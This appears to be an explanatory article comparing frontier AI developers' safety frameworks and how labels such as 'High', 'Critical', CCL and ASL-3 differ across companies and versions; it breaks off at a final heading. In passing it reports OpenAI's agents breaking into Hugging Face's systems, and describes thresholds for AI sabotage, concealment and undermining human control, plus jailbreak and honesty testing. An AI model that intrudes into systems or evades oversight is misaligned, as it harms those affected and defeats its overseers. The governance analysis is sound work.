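# Comparing AI Developers' Danger Thresholds: What "Critical", "High" and "ASL-3" Mean, and Attempts at a Common Vocabulary

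## What capability thresholds are and who publishes them

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI model could cause severe harm, for example by giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. Developers of the most capable models publish their thresholds in policies called safety frameworks, and commit to stronger protections once a model reaches one. Each developer sets and names its own thresholds, and the names do not form a common scale.

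Developers use the word "critical" differently. Google DeepMind calls every one of its main thresholds a Critical Capability Level. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons covers a model that helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, and Critical is the higher. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model's biological and chemical capability is High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can run the whole production cycle through connected equipment without a human.

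Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Level lies closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical, since both concern attackers of limited means and neither requires a new kind of weapon. The match is loose, because a "medium resourced" group may well include trained scientists, whereas OpenAI's High concerns novices. Still, a reader who knew only that one company's model had reached a "critical" level and another's had reached "high" would probably rank the two wrongly. The labels do appear without their definitions, as in the headline of CNA's November 2026 news report *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

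### A condition, a test and a consequence

Safety frameworks share an if-then structure, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) separates into two components. The developer specifies in advance the conditions under which continuing without extra protection could be too dangerous. It also commits to reducing the risk, or holding back further development and release, if a model meets those conditions. Applying this commitment requires testing whether the model meets them.

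OpenAI's High level for biology shows the sequence. The condition is the help to novices described above, and OpenAI runs evaluations during development and before release to see whether a model may meet it. If so, OpenAI must protect the model against theft to its High security standard, and it must also have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model outside the company. Safeguards are the protections that a threshold triggers, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, restricting access, and securing its weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model without the developer's controls. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what is needed, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

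At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards earlier, while the model is still in development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It also commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model the company had placed at this level, because of the model's hacking ability.

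Developers test models only at intervals, so a model could pass a threshold between tests. To guard against this, Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds slightly below its Critical Capability Levels, based on test results, expert assessments and other information. Reaching an alert threshold triggers a closer assessment and a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. If the model is still far from the Critical Capability Level, Google DeepMind may move the alert threshold instead.

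The promises on the "then" side vary in strength. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025 edition), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' frameworks. All twelve contained some protections on release, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

### Uplift, baseline and marginal risk

Most threshold definitions are based on uplift, which is how much more someone can do with a model than without it. If a biology student can work out three of ten steps in a laboratory procedure with a search engine and six with the model, the uplift is three steps. A developer can measure it in an uplift trial, giving some participants the model and others only ordinary tools.

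The baseline is the situation without the model, and developers define it differently. OpenAI's High level for biology assumes unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. Anthropic at one time used "2023-level online resources", as quoted in the March 2025 edition of METR's comparison. The choice can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. If a student could reach step three of a task with the tools of 2021 and step six with last year's model, a new model that also takes the student to step six adds three steps over the 2021 tools but nothing over last year's model. A baseline fixed in the past keeps the threshold from moving up each time a slightly better model comes out.

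Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already make possible. Google DeepMind defines its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI, but it considers marginal risk when deciding whether to release a model that has reached one. If other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, it reasons that releasing its own adds little risk, which can count in favor of release.

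OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) uses "baseline" in a second sense. Its "safety baselines" are rules on which models the company may release or develop further, and are unrelated to the baseline against which uplift is measured.

Developers publish their findings mostly in system cards, reports that accompany a new model and give its test results and any conclusions about thresholds. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, Anthropic's tests included uplift trials with novices, an assessment of how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and a public set of biology questions called LAB-Bench. The system card is usually the place to look for the baseline and the test behind a label.

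### Ability before safeguards and harm after them

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. If a model can guide a novice through making a known weapon, its developer might train it to refuse, monitor for attempts to get around the refusals, and close the accounts behind them. The model's underlying ability may not change, but the expected harm from releasing it falls.

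A developer can set a threshold on a model's ability or on the harm expected after safeguards. The model in this example exceeds the first kind of threshold however good its safeguards are, but it may fall below the second. So a model can reach a dangerous level of ability and still be an acceptable risk to release. A comparison between companies is misleading if it treats one company's statement about ability as equivalent to another's statement about risk.

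The 2023 beta of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had four grades, from Low to Critical, and OpenAI planned to grade each model both with and without safeguards. The tests without safeguards would include variants trained specially for the dangerous task. The grade without safeguards determined how tightly OpenAI would secure the model. The grade with safeguards determined whether OpenAI could release it (Medium or below) or develop it further (High or below). Since April 2025, High and Critical have described only what a model can do. A High grade now requires safeguards instead of barring release, and OpenAI can release the model if it separately judges those safeguards sufficient.

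The "expected harm" in Google DeepMind's definitions is the harm expected from a model without mitigations. Google DeepMind first asks whether the model has reached the level, then assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. For a Critical Capability Level, it adds a safety case, an argument that others can examine for why the remaining risk is acceptable.

Most frameworks rely on ability because it is easier to test than harm. Pistillo describes capability levels as a proxy for risk, meaning that developers presume a certain ability brings an unacceptable danger without protections. A threshold on harm would be closer to what people care about. For example, it might forbid any release that raises the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. But to apply it, a developer would have to estimate how many attackers would try, how skilled they are and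 how well defenders would respond, and no test of the model supplies those figures. Capability thresholds avoid this problem, but they are reliable only to the extent that the reasoning connecting the ability to the harm is sound.

### From one policy in 2023 to at least twelve

METR traces the idea to its own work in 2023. Anthropic was the first company to adopt it, publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI published a beta of its framework on 18 December 2023, acknowledging Anthropic's type of policy and encouraging others to do something similar. Google DeepMind published its first version on 17 May 2024. Its areas of concern were autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), a record in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. These texts change often. Google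 DeepMind's version 3.1 dates from April 2026, and OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Four days after Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework, the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea announced voluntary commitments by sixteen organisations at the AI Seoul Summit. The signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. More organisations had joined by then. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is the official record.

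The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), obliges each signatory to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Signatories must explain how they arrived at the thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. The text does not list or name levels, or quantify "severe". Signatories may define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the context of deployment. One company can therefore base its threshold on a model's capabilities and another on the risk remaining after safeguards, and both will meet the commitment. The text itself combines the two approaches, since signatories also agree to continue only if residual risks would stay below the same thresholds.

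Twenty-seven nations agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, published as the summit closed.

METR counted twelve companies with a published framework in March 2025 and again that December. It noted that others, such as IBM and Samsung, had published similar documents, so twelve is a minimum. Ten of the twelve were among the first sixteen signatories; Magic and NVIDIA were not. The table gives METR's findings as of December 2025.

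| Developer | Title of the document | Capability thresholds? | Dangers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes | CBRN weapons, AI research, cyber operations |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Yes | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Yes | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, machine-learning research, misalignment |
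| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Yes | Cyberattack, AI research, autonomous replication, biological weapons |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | No | Loss of control, misuse |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Yes | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Yes | Biological threats, cyberattack |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | No | Malicious use, harmful outputs |
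| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Yes | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, automated AI research |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Yes | Malicious use, loss of control |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | No | Cyberattack, CBRN, manipulation, discrimination at scale |

Several of these documents use the term "critical". Amazon and Google DeepMind use it for their thresholds in general, while Microsoft uses it for the highest of four risk levels and Meta ranks it above "high" and "moderate".

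The documents have no common name either, as the table's second column shows, and researchers and lawmakers use still other terms. METR writes of "frontier AI safety policies" and Pistillo of "Frontier Safety Policies"; drafts of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI call for a "Safety and Security Framework", and California's Senate Bill 53 for a "frontier AI framework". "Safety framework", the phrase in the Seoul text, is the plainest general term. Microsoft and OpenAI each have a document called the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI's covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act and exists alongside its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI warns that its two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so a reference to "OpenAI's framework" is incomplete unless it names the document and its version.

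## Working out what each developer's label names

A label can describe what a model can do, the protections around it, or the risk that remains with those protections in place, and a reader has to know which before comparing two labels. Suppose a model can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, its developer has added filters that block such answers, and the developer now thinks misuse is unlikely. One company might report "High capability", a second "ASL-3 protections" and a third "moderate risk", and all three could be right.

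If a developer strengthens its filters, a label that describes a model's abilities stays the same, one that describes risk may fall, and one that describes protections may rise. A higher label can therefore indicate greater danger at one company but partly reflect stronger protections at another.

Companies have also changed what a label means without renaming it. Anthropic did this with "ASL" in 2024 and OpenAI with "High" in 2025, so a reader needs to know which version of the framework is meant as well as its name.

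### The versions in force in December 2026

Anthropic revises its policy most often. Anthropic (2026) lists the editions on a public page, starting with version 1.0 of September 2023. Five of the nine editions so far took effect between February and July 2026. The latest known is version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), in force since 8 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported on 12 November that the newest dated entry on the company's policy page was a risk report from August, so Anthropic had probably not issued another edition by then.

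OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still appears, from public evidence, to be version 2 of 15 April 2025. Constantin reported a rewrite in August 2026, but no published version has come to light. Two weeks after that report, OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 framework when it placed its Astra model at the Critical level, so "High" and "Critical" keep their 2025 meanings.

However, OpenAI's practice now goes beyond that text. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. It also describes training without live internet access and monitoring of every internal use in which a model has tools. The post presents these as changes made since July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Readers therefore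 need both the post and the framework to know what OpenAI does with a dangerous model.

The separate Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) announced in May, has its own risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework has no High or Critical level for manipulation, so a statement about OpenAI's "tier" for manipulation must come from the Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic's policy also leaves legal definitions to other documents. It uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense, while separate compliance documents cover statutory definitions such as California's.

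Google DeepMind's current framework is version 3.1, from April 2026. The descriptions below of the Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI frameworks follow the 2025 editions. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, so anyone judging a new model from these companies should first check for a later edition.

### ASL: from a class of model to a set of protections

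Anthropic took the idea of AI Safety Levels (ASLs) from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous pathogens. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, "ASL-3" referred both to a set of safety measures and to any model dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic also committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the levels as the required protections. Anthropic's own changelog records that the term also referred to models, which is why many people still speak of "an ASL-3 model".

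Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) separated the two uses of "ASL". It defined the ASL Standards as "a set of technical and operational measures" for training and deploying models safely, and gave the dangerous abilities a separate name, Capability Thresholds. Anthropic said this let it match protections to particular abilities instead of assigning a whole model to a category, as it had before.

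The same revision changed which abilities called for ASL-3. Under the 2023 policy, a model would have needed ASL-3 measures if it could, to a specified degree, copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic then decided that this level of ability did not warrant ASL-3, and from October 2024 it led only to more testing and quicker preparation of stronger safeguards. The same model could therefore have been "ASL-3" in September 2024 but not in November.

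ASL-3 had two parts, a Security Standard against theft of the model and a Deployment Standard against misuse, and a threshold could require one part or the other. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding plan for both. For deployment, filters called classifiers would check users' requests and the model's answers in real time, and slower monitoring would look for misuse that the filters missed. A rapid-response process would patch newly found jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its refusals. For security, more than one person would have to approve access to the model's weights, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders.

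The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model that was far enough from every threshold for the existing ASL-2 protections to suffice. It also allowed this for a model that had passed a threshold, provided that Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need stronger ones. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had concluded that the model had passed the threshold. It could do this only because the label describes protections, so activating ASL-3 did not imply that a model had crossed a threshold.

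Anthropic's thresholds in this period had their own numbers, which did not always match the ASL numbers. The AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned automating the work of entry-level AI researchers, required the ASL-3 Security Standard rather than ASL-4, along with a written case about the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. ASL-3 security also came to cover fewer threats in May 2025, when Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from those it had to withstand. Previously, Anthropic had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It argued that the dangers in question did not depend much on a few employees able to steal a model.

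#### What the 2026 rewrite left

Version 3.0, of February 2026, limited the term ASL to the protections Anthropic maintains for existing models. For more capable future models, Anthropic has replaced specific lists of controls, which it found "overly rigid", with a description of the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk from its systems. Version 3.4 does not define ASL-4. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic said the rewrite kept what had worked in the policy and made the company's decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026).

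Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" to describe its current protections. Under its policy, the company will maintain or improve on these protections for models that pass its threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, which its system cards call CB-1. For models that pass the threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, it plans protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses. Alongside this plan, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with "RAND SL4", a level on a five-step scale from the research institute RAND. SL4 means security able to withstand most routine operations by the leading state hacking groups. It is unrelated to ASL-4.

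One column of Anthropic's table lists what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do. The other lists stricter measures that it recommends for every frontier developer but says it cannot commit to alone. Anthropic explains this as a collective action problem, because if a careful developer paused and others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its earlier policy had committed it to bringing its own risk down to an acceptable level regardless of what others did. Under version 3.4, the SL4 recommendation is not a promise by Anthropic.

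Version 3.4 has four thresholds, and only the two on weapons are defined solely by what a model can do. A third covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage with lasting catastrophic effects. A system meets it only if people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive assets, and it has some ability to act on its own and hide what it does. This is why Anthropic heads the column "capability or usage threshold". The same model could meet the threshold inside an AI company, where it helps to train its successor, but not when a customer uses it in a spreadsheet.

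The fourth, on automated research and development, can be met in two ways. A model could be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which the policy takes to mean within a factor of five. Alternatively, the pace of AI progress could double for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automation. The doubling concerns progress and not the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic gives a calculation to show the difference. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient. Together these make a ninefold gain:

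3 × 3 = 9

Double the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81

To meet this part of the test, the pace must be twice both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without that help over at least three generations of models. An 81-fold gain in a year would qualify, while an 18-fold gain, which looks like a doubling, would fall far short. Since July 2026 Anthropic has also made clear that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if progress would have been slower without AI tools.

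A threshold of this kind applies to a company's rate of progress more than to any one model. In November 2026, Anthropic made two statements about it that appear to conflict. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the automated research threshold. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, dated 10 November, said that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. As Zinner observes, both can be true, because the system card is about one model and the filing is about where the company expects its research to go.

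Meeting this threshold commits Anthropic to a programme of work but does not automatically pause development. Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical AI development inside the company, run ambitious security projects, and examine Claude's tendencies systematically. It publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and must send them to an outside reviewer if the public version omits information that matters to the overall assessment. It commits to delaying development only in certain situations, which depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead, for example, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes the lead is significant.

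In the Risk Reports, Anthropic also estimates how much risk remains from each danger after its protections, and judges whether the benefits justify it. One heading in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is "Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low", meaning the risk that someone trains a model to have harmful hidden aims. This "low" is a judgment about the remaining risk, and is not comparable to the grade "Low" that OpenAI used until 2025. The report also describes changes since the previous report to two of the thresholds, automated research and novel weapons. Even consecutive reports from one company may therefore use different thresholds.

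A developer's decision to slow down is weak evidence that a model has crossed a threshold. In late November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, and that it had put off training its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that no safety incident caused the delay and that the company had acted proactively. Nothing in the announcement ties the slowdown to a threshold in the policy.

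### "High" at OpenAI before and after April 2025

OpenAI's 2023 grades covered four areas: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion, and the model's ability to act autonomously. A model's overall grade was its highest in any area.

Until April 2025, OpenAI could release a model only if it was graded Medium or below with its safeguards in place. The company therefore had a reason to strengthen a High model's safeguards until it was graded Medium on a new test. Since then, a High grade has described only what the model can do, and a model graded High requires safeguards.

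If OpenAI's safeguards work well, it could release a model that can help a biology student make a known pathogen under either the 2023 or the 2025 rules, but the published label would differ. The 2023 rules would have graded the model High without safeguards and Medium with them, so OpenAI could have released it as a Medium model. Under the 2025 rules it is High, and OpenAI can release it as a High model with safeguards. If the safeguards work badly, neither set of rules allows release. OpenAI has released models that it treats as High, starting with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, which it could not have done if High were still a final grade given after counting safeguards.

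In a chart of OpenAI's models over time, a step from "Medium" in a 2024 system card to "High" in a 2025 one may reflect a more capable model, or only the change from grades that count safeguards to grades that leave them out. The two cards are comparable only if the older one gives its grade without safeguards.

The rewrite also removed Low and Medium, so a model below High now has no grade, and readers cannot tell how far below High it was. OpenAI took persuasion off its list of areas with thresholds, added AI self-improvement, and narrowed CBRN to biological and chemical weapons. If a recent system card doesn't mention persuasion, that is not evidence that the model would have scored Low on it in 2023.

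The two versions also set different conditions for release. The earlier rule relied on a grade from OpenAI's tests of the model with its safeguards in place, while the present rule requires a judgment that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the change, promised stronger requirements for what those words mean in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post comparing the two texts, found the new one clearer on how tests and safeguards fit together, but complained that its sections on safeguards give no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The criticism has force, because a company can apply a standard of sufficiency more or less strictly without changing its wording. The older rule also involved judgment, since OpenAI designed the tests and decided where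 Medium ended.

"Critical" changed in a similar way. The grade once stopped further development, but OpenAI can now release a Critical model if it judges the protections adequate. In its announcement about Astra, OpenAI rates the model Critical for cyberattacks and describes the safeguards for releasing it.

### Critical Capability Levels at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind uses "critical" in "Critical Capability Level" (CCL) as in "critical temperature", to mean the point at which something changes. The word applies to every CCL, and the company has no "high" level below them.

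Each CCL belongs to a domain, and its name usually carries a number. Version 3.0, from September 2025, had levels for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and two for machine-learning research, covering its acceleration and its automation. It also had levels for instrumental reasoning, which concern a model's ability to undermine human control, and described its approach to these as exploratory. Most of the levels were labelled "Level 1". The number counts steps within a domain, so "Cyber Uplift Level 1" is the first level defined for help with cyberattacks. A Level 1 danger can still be serious, and Level 1s in different domains are not equivalent.

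For each CCL in the misuse and research domains, Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale to recommend how well to protect the model's weights. Version 3.0 recommended security in line with RAND's level 2 for the CBRN and cyber CCLs, and level 4 for the CCL on automating AI research. A model could therefore reach a CCL labelled "Level 1" and need "level 4" security, because the two numbers belong to different scales.

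Google DeepMind requires a safety case before it makes a model that has reached a CCL generally available. For the levels on machine-learning research, it also asks for one before large-scale internal use, since a model can speed up AI development without being released to the public. Security against theft also applies before release, because an unreleased model can be stolen.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

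Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 starts with catastrophic outcomes that Meta wants to prevent, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people of modest skill. Meta works out the scenarios that could lead to these outcomes, then assesses how much a model would help someone carry them out. A model is Moderate if it gives no significant help. It is High if it gives significant help but would not enable anyone to complete a scenario. It is Critical if it would uniquely enable at least one scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned form of release.

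The last condition makes the label depend on safeguards. Meta also intends to use mitigations to bring a High model down to Moderate, and does not release it until it has. Its "High" therefore blocks release until protections improve, much as OpenAI's did in 2023. Since April 2025, however, OpenAI has been able to announce that a model is High on the day it launches it, while a model that Meta still rates High stays inside a small research team. At Critical, Meta stops development and limits access to a few experts.

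The form of release affects Meta's rating because it determines who controls the protections. If Meta runs a model on its own servers, it can filter requests and close accounts. If it publishes the weights for download, as it did with its Llama models, anyone can remove the refusals and run the model without Meta's filters. The same model could be rated Moderate in the first case and High in the second, so a Meta rating is incomplete unless it specifies the form of release.

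Meta launched its Muse Spark model in April 2026 under what it called an updated Advanced AI Scaling Framework, so it is safest to apply the 2025 definitions only to earlier models.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) rates each dangerous ability it tracks as Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI used the same names for its 2023 grades, but Microsoft does not grade each model twice. It first checks quickly for signs that a model is near the frontier in a tracked ability. If so, it tests more deeply and combines the results with other factors, including what system-level protections might achieve and how much the model adds to tools already available. The resulting level is closer to an overall judgment of risk than OpenAI's present labels are. High and Critical models go through further review and need mitigations before release, and Microsoft says it will pause development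 and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

Amazon's term, Critical Capability Threshold, looks almost the same as Google DeepMind's and works in nearly the same way. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) defines it as a level of ability in a given area that could endanger public safety. Each area has one such threshold, with no numbered steps, so "critical" at Amazon means that a model has crossed the only threshold in that area. Amazon tests the model's ability first and its safeguards separately, and says it will not deploy a model beyond a threshold without appropriate safeguards.

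xAI did something different in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, which gives numbers. For malicious use, it would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as those for help with weapons. For loss of control, it relied on MASK, a public test of whether a model will state something it does not believe when a user puts pressure on it. The system had to be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases.

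Both figures describe how a system behaves with its protections on. A model with deep knowledge of pathogens would pass if it answered 3 restricted questions in 100, while a much weaker model that answered all 100, mostly wrongly, would fail. xAI also lists public tests of biological and cyber knowledge, which bear on ability, but its release criteria rest on the refusal and honesty rates. These thresholds are the easiest in the industry to check but among the hardest to compare with other developers' thresholds. A pass shows that the system usually refuses, but not what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals or obtained the weights, which is what OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's CCLs concern.

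### The labels side by side

The table gives each label's meaning in the edition named. "Before release" refers to what the developer must do before offering the model outside the company, and "during development" covers training, storage and internal use.

| Label | What it names | Safeguards already counted? | Before release | During development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL (2023) | A class of model, and the protections it needs | No, for the model | Protections for that level in place | Pause if protections for the next level are not ready |
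| Anthropic, ASL-3 (October 2024 to February 2026) | A set of protections | The label is the safeguards | Required if the model has passed a matching threshold | Security for stored weights |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 (since February 2026) | Protections now in use | The label is the safeguards | Anthropic plans to keep or improve them | Security for stored weights |
| Anthropic, CB-1 and CB-2 (version 3.4) | Ability | No | ASL-3 protections; for CB-2, over more uses | Security as part of ASL-3 |
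| Anthropic, high-stakes misalignment (version 3.4) | Ability together with how people use the system | No | Risk Reports covering capabilities, tendencies and monitoring | The same reports cover internal use |
| Anthropic, automated R&D (version 3.4) | Pace of AI progress, or ability to replace research staff | No | Risk Reports, with outside review if heavily redacted | Logging, security projects, alignment tests; delay only in some competitive situations |
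| OpenAI, Low to Critical (2023) | Grade of risk, given twice | Once without, once with | Medium or below, with safeguards | High or below, with safeguards |
| OpenAI, High (since April 2025) | Ability | No | Safeguards that OpenAI judges sufficient | Security to the High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical (since April 2025) | Ability | No | Safeguards to a Critical standard | Safeguards required; halt until OpenAI has specified them |
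| Google DeepMind, CCL | Ability, by domain | No | Safety case for the remaining risk | Security by level; safety case for large internal use at research levels |
| Meta, Moderate to Critical (2025) | How far a model enables a catastrophic outcome in a given release | Partly; mitigations can lower the rating | Moderate only | High: small research team; Critical: stop |
| Microsoft, Low to Critical (2025) | Risk from each tracked ability | Partly | Review and mitigations at High and Critical | Pause if Microsoft cannot mitigate the risk |
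| Amazon, Critical Capability Threshold (2025) | Ability | No | Appropriate safeguards | Main commitment concerns release |
| xAI, benchmark limits (2025) | Behaviour of the protected system | Yes | Under 1 in 20 restricted requests answered; under half dishonest on MASK | Limits apply to release |

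## Reading how a developer says a threshold was reached

Developers differ in how sure they are when they announce that a model has reached a threshold. One may have seen its model show a dangerous capability, while another may only have been unable to rule it out. Both may publish the same kind of label and apply strong safeguards, so the verb in the announcement matters as much as the level.

### What each phrase commits a developer to

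Developers mostly test their own models, so a model's classification can depend on whether the developer has to prove danger or safety. For example, a model might answer most laboratory questions well but never have helped a real novice through a whole procedure. A developer that has to prove danger would treat this model as below the threshold until someone shows it is dangerous, while one that has to prove safety would treat it as over the threshold until tests show it is safe.

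| Phrase | What the developer asserts | Burden of proof | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reached" or "meets" | The model has the ability | On showing danger, and the developer says it has done so | All safeguards for that level |
| "Treated as High" | The model may have the ability | On showing safety | The same safeguards as for "reached" |
| "Provisionally activated" | Protections are on and the finding is open | On showing safety | Protections apply, but the developer may withdraw them |
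| "Cannot rule out" | Early results are too strong to clear the model | On showing safety, while testing continues | Interim controls, pauses and more tests |
| "Alert threshold passed" | The model is near the level but below it | On showing danger | Closer testing and a response plan |
| "Not reached" | The model is below the level | Varies, and developers often leave it unstated | No new safeguards for that level |

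Of these, only "alert threshold" is a framework term, used by Google DeepMind. The rest are ordinary English, and a developer can switch between them within one document.

Claims that a threshold was "not reached" need the most care, because tests can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. OpenAI notes in its system cards that its tests give a lower bound, since better prompting or further training might draw out more ability. In April 2025, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group determined that o3 and o4-mini did not reach High in any area. Three months later, OpenAI described its previous models as "on the cusp" of High in biology. "Do not reach" can describe a model far below the threshold or one just under it.

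### Claude Opus 4: protections before a finding

Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution in May 2025. Its policy at the time required stronger protections unless it had determined that a model was far enough below the thresholds. Anthropic had made that determination for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but warned that models in the near future might need stronger protections.

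Under that rule, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 because it had not cleared Opus 4. It nevertheless presented the step as a choice, saying its policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure it needed. It also said it wanted to develop and refine the protections before it had to depend on them. One of the newer controls limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights, to make it easier to catch a thief copying such large files.

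Anthropic left open whether Opus 4 had passed the ASL-3 threshold. It said it would keep testing and might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that the model had not. It did rule out the need for protections beyond ASL-3.

One commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* could not see how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had. The safeguards are the same in both cases, but only in the first is Anthropic making a claim about what the model can do.

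### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5: High without definitive evidence

OpenAI took a similar step two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and use a computer. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model met its definition of High, which concerns help to novices. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway and activated the matching safeguards.

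The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on 350 virology troubleshooting questions. It scored highest on questions about repairing faulty laboratory protocols, but remained below the median expert score of 42%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten questions that require a thorough literature search, and it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience, but found that it still gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

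OpenAI justified the label by saying that each new model had looked only slightly better than the last, but that these small improvements could together carry a model over the threshold. This reasoning fits a gradual trend, where no single release is an obvious point to change the label. It also means that the change from "not reached" in April to "High" in July is not evidence of a jump in ability.

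Three weeks after the release of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeated the wording about definitive evidence. This wording applied to gpt-5-thinking, the slower reasoning model in the GPT-5 system, which also contains a fast model and a router that chooses between them. "GPT-5 reached High" would therefore be inaccurate, because OpenAI treated only gpt-5-thinking as High and did not claim that it had reached the threshold.

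Reporters soon left out the qualifier. Axios wrote in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* that ChatGPT agent "did indeed rate 'high'". It also described Critical as the level at which a model is unsafe to release, but OpenAI had dropped that rule in April 2025.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro: an alert short of the level

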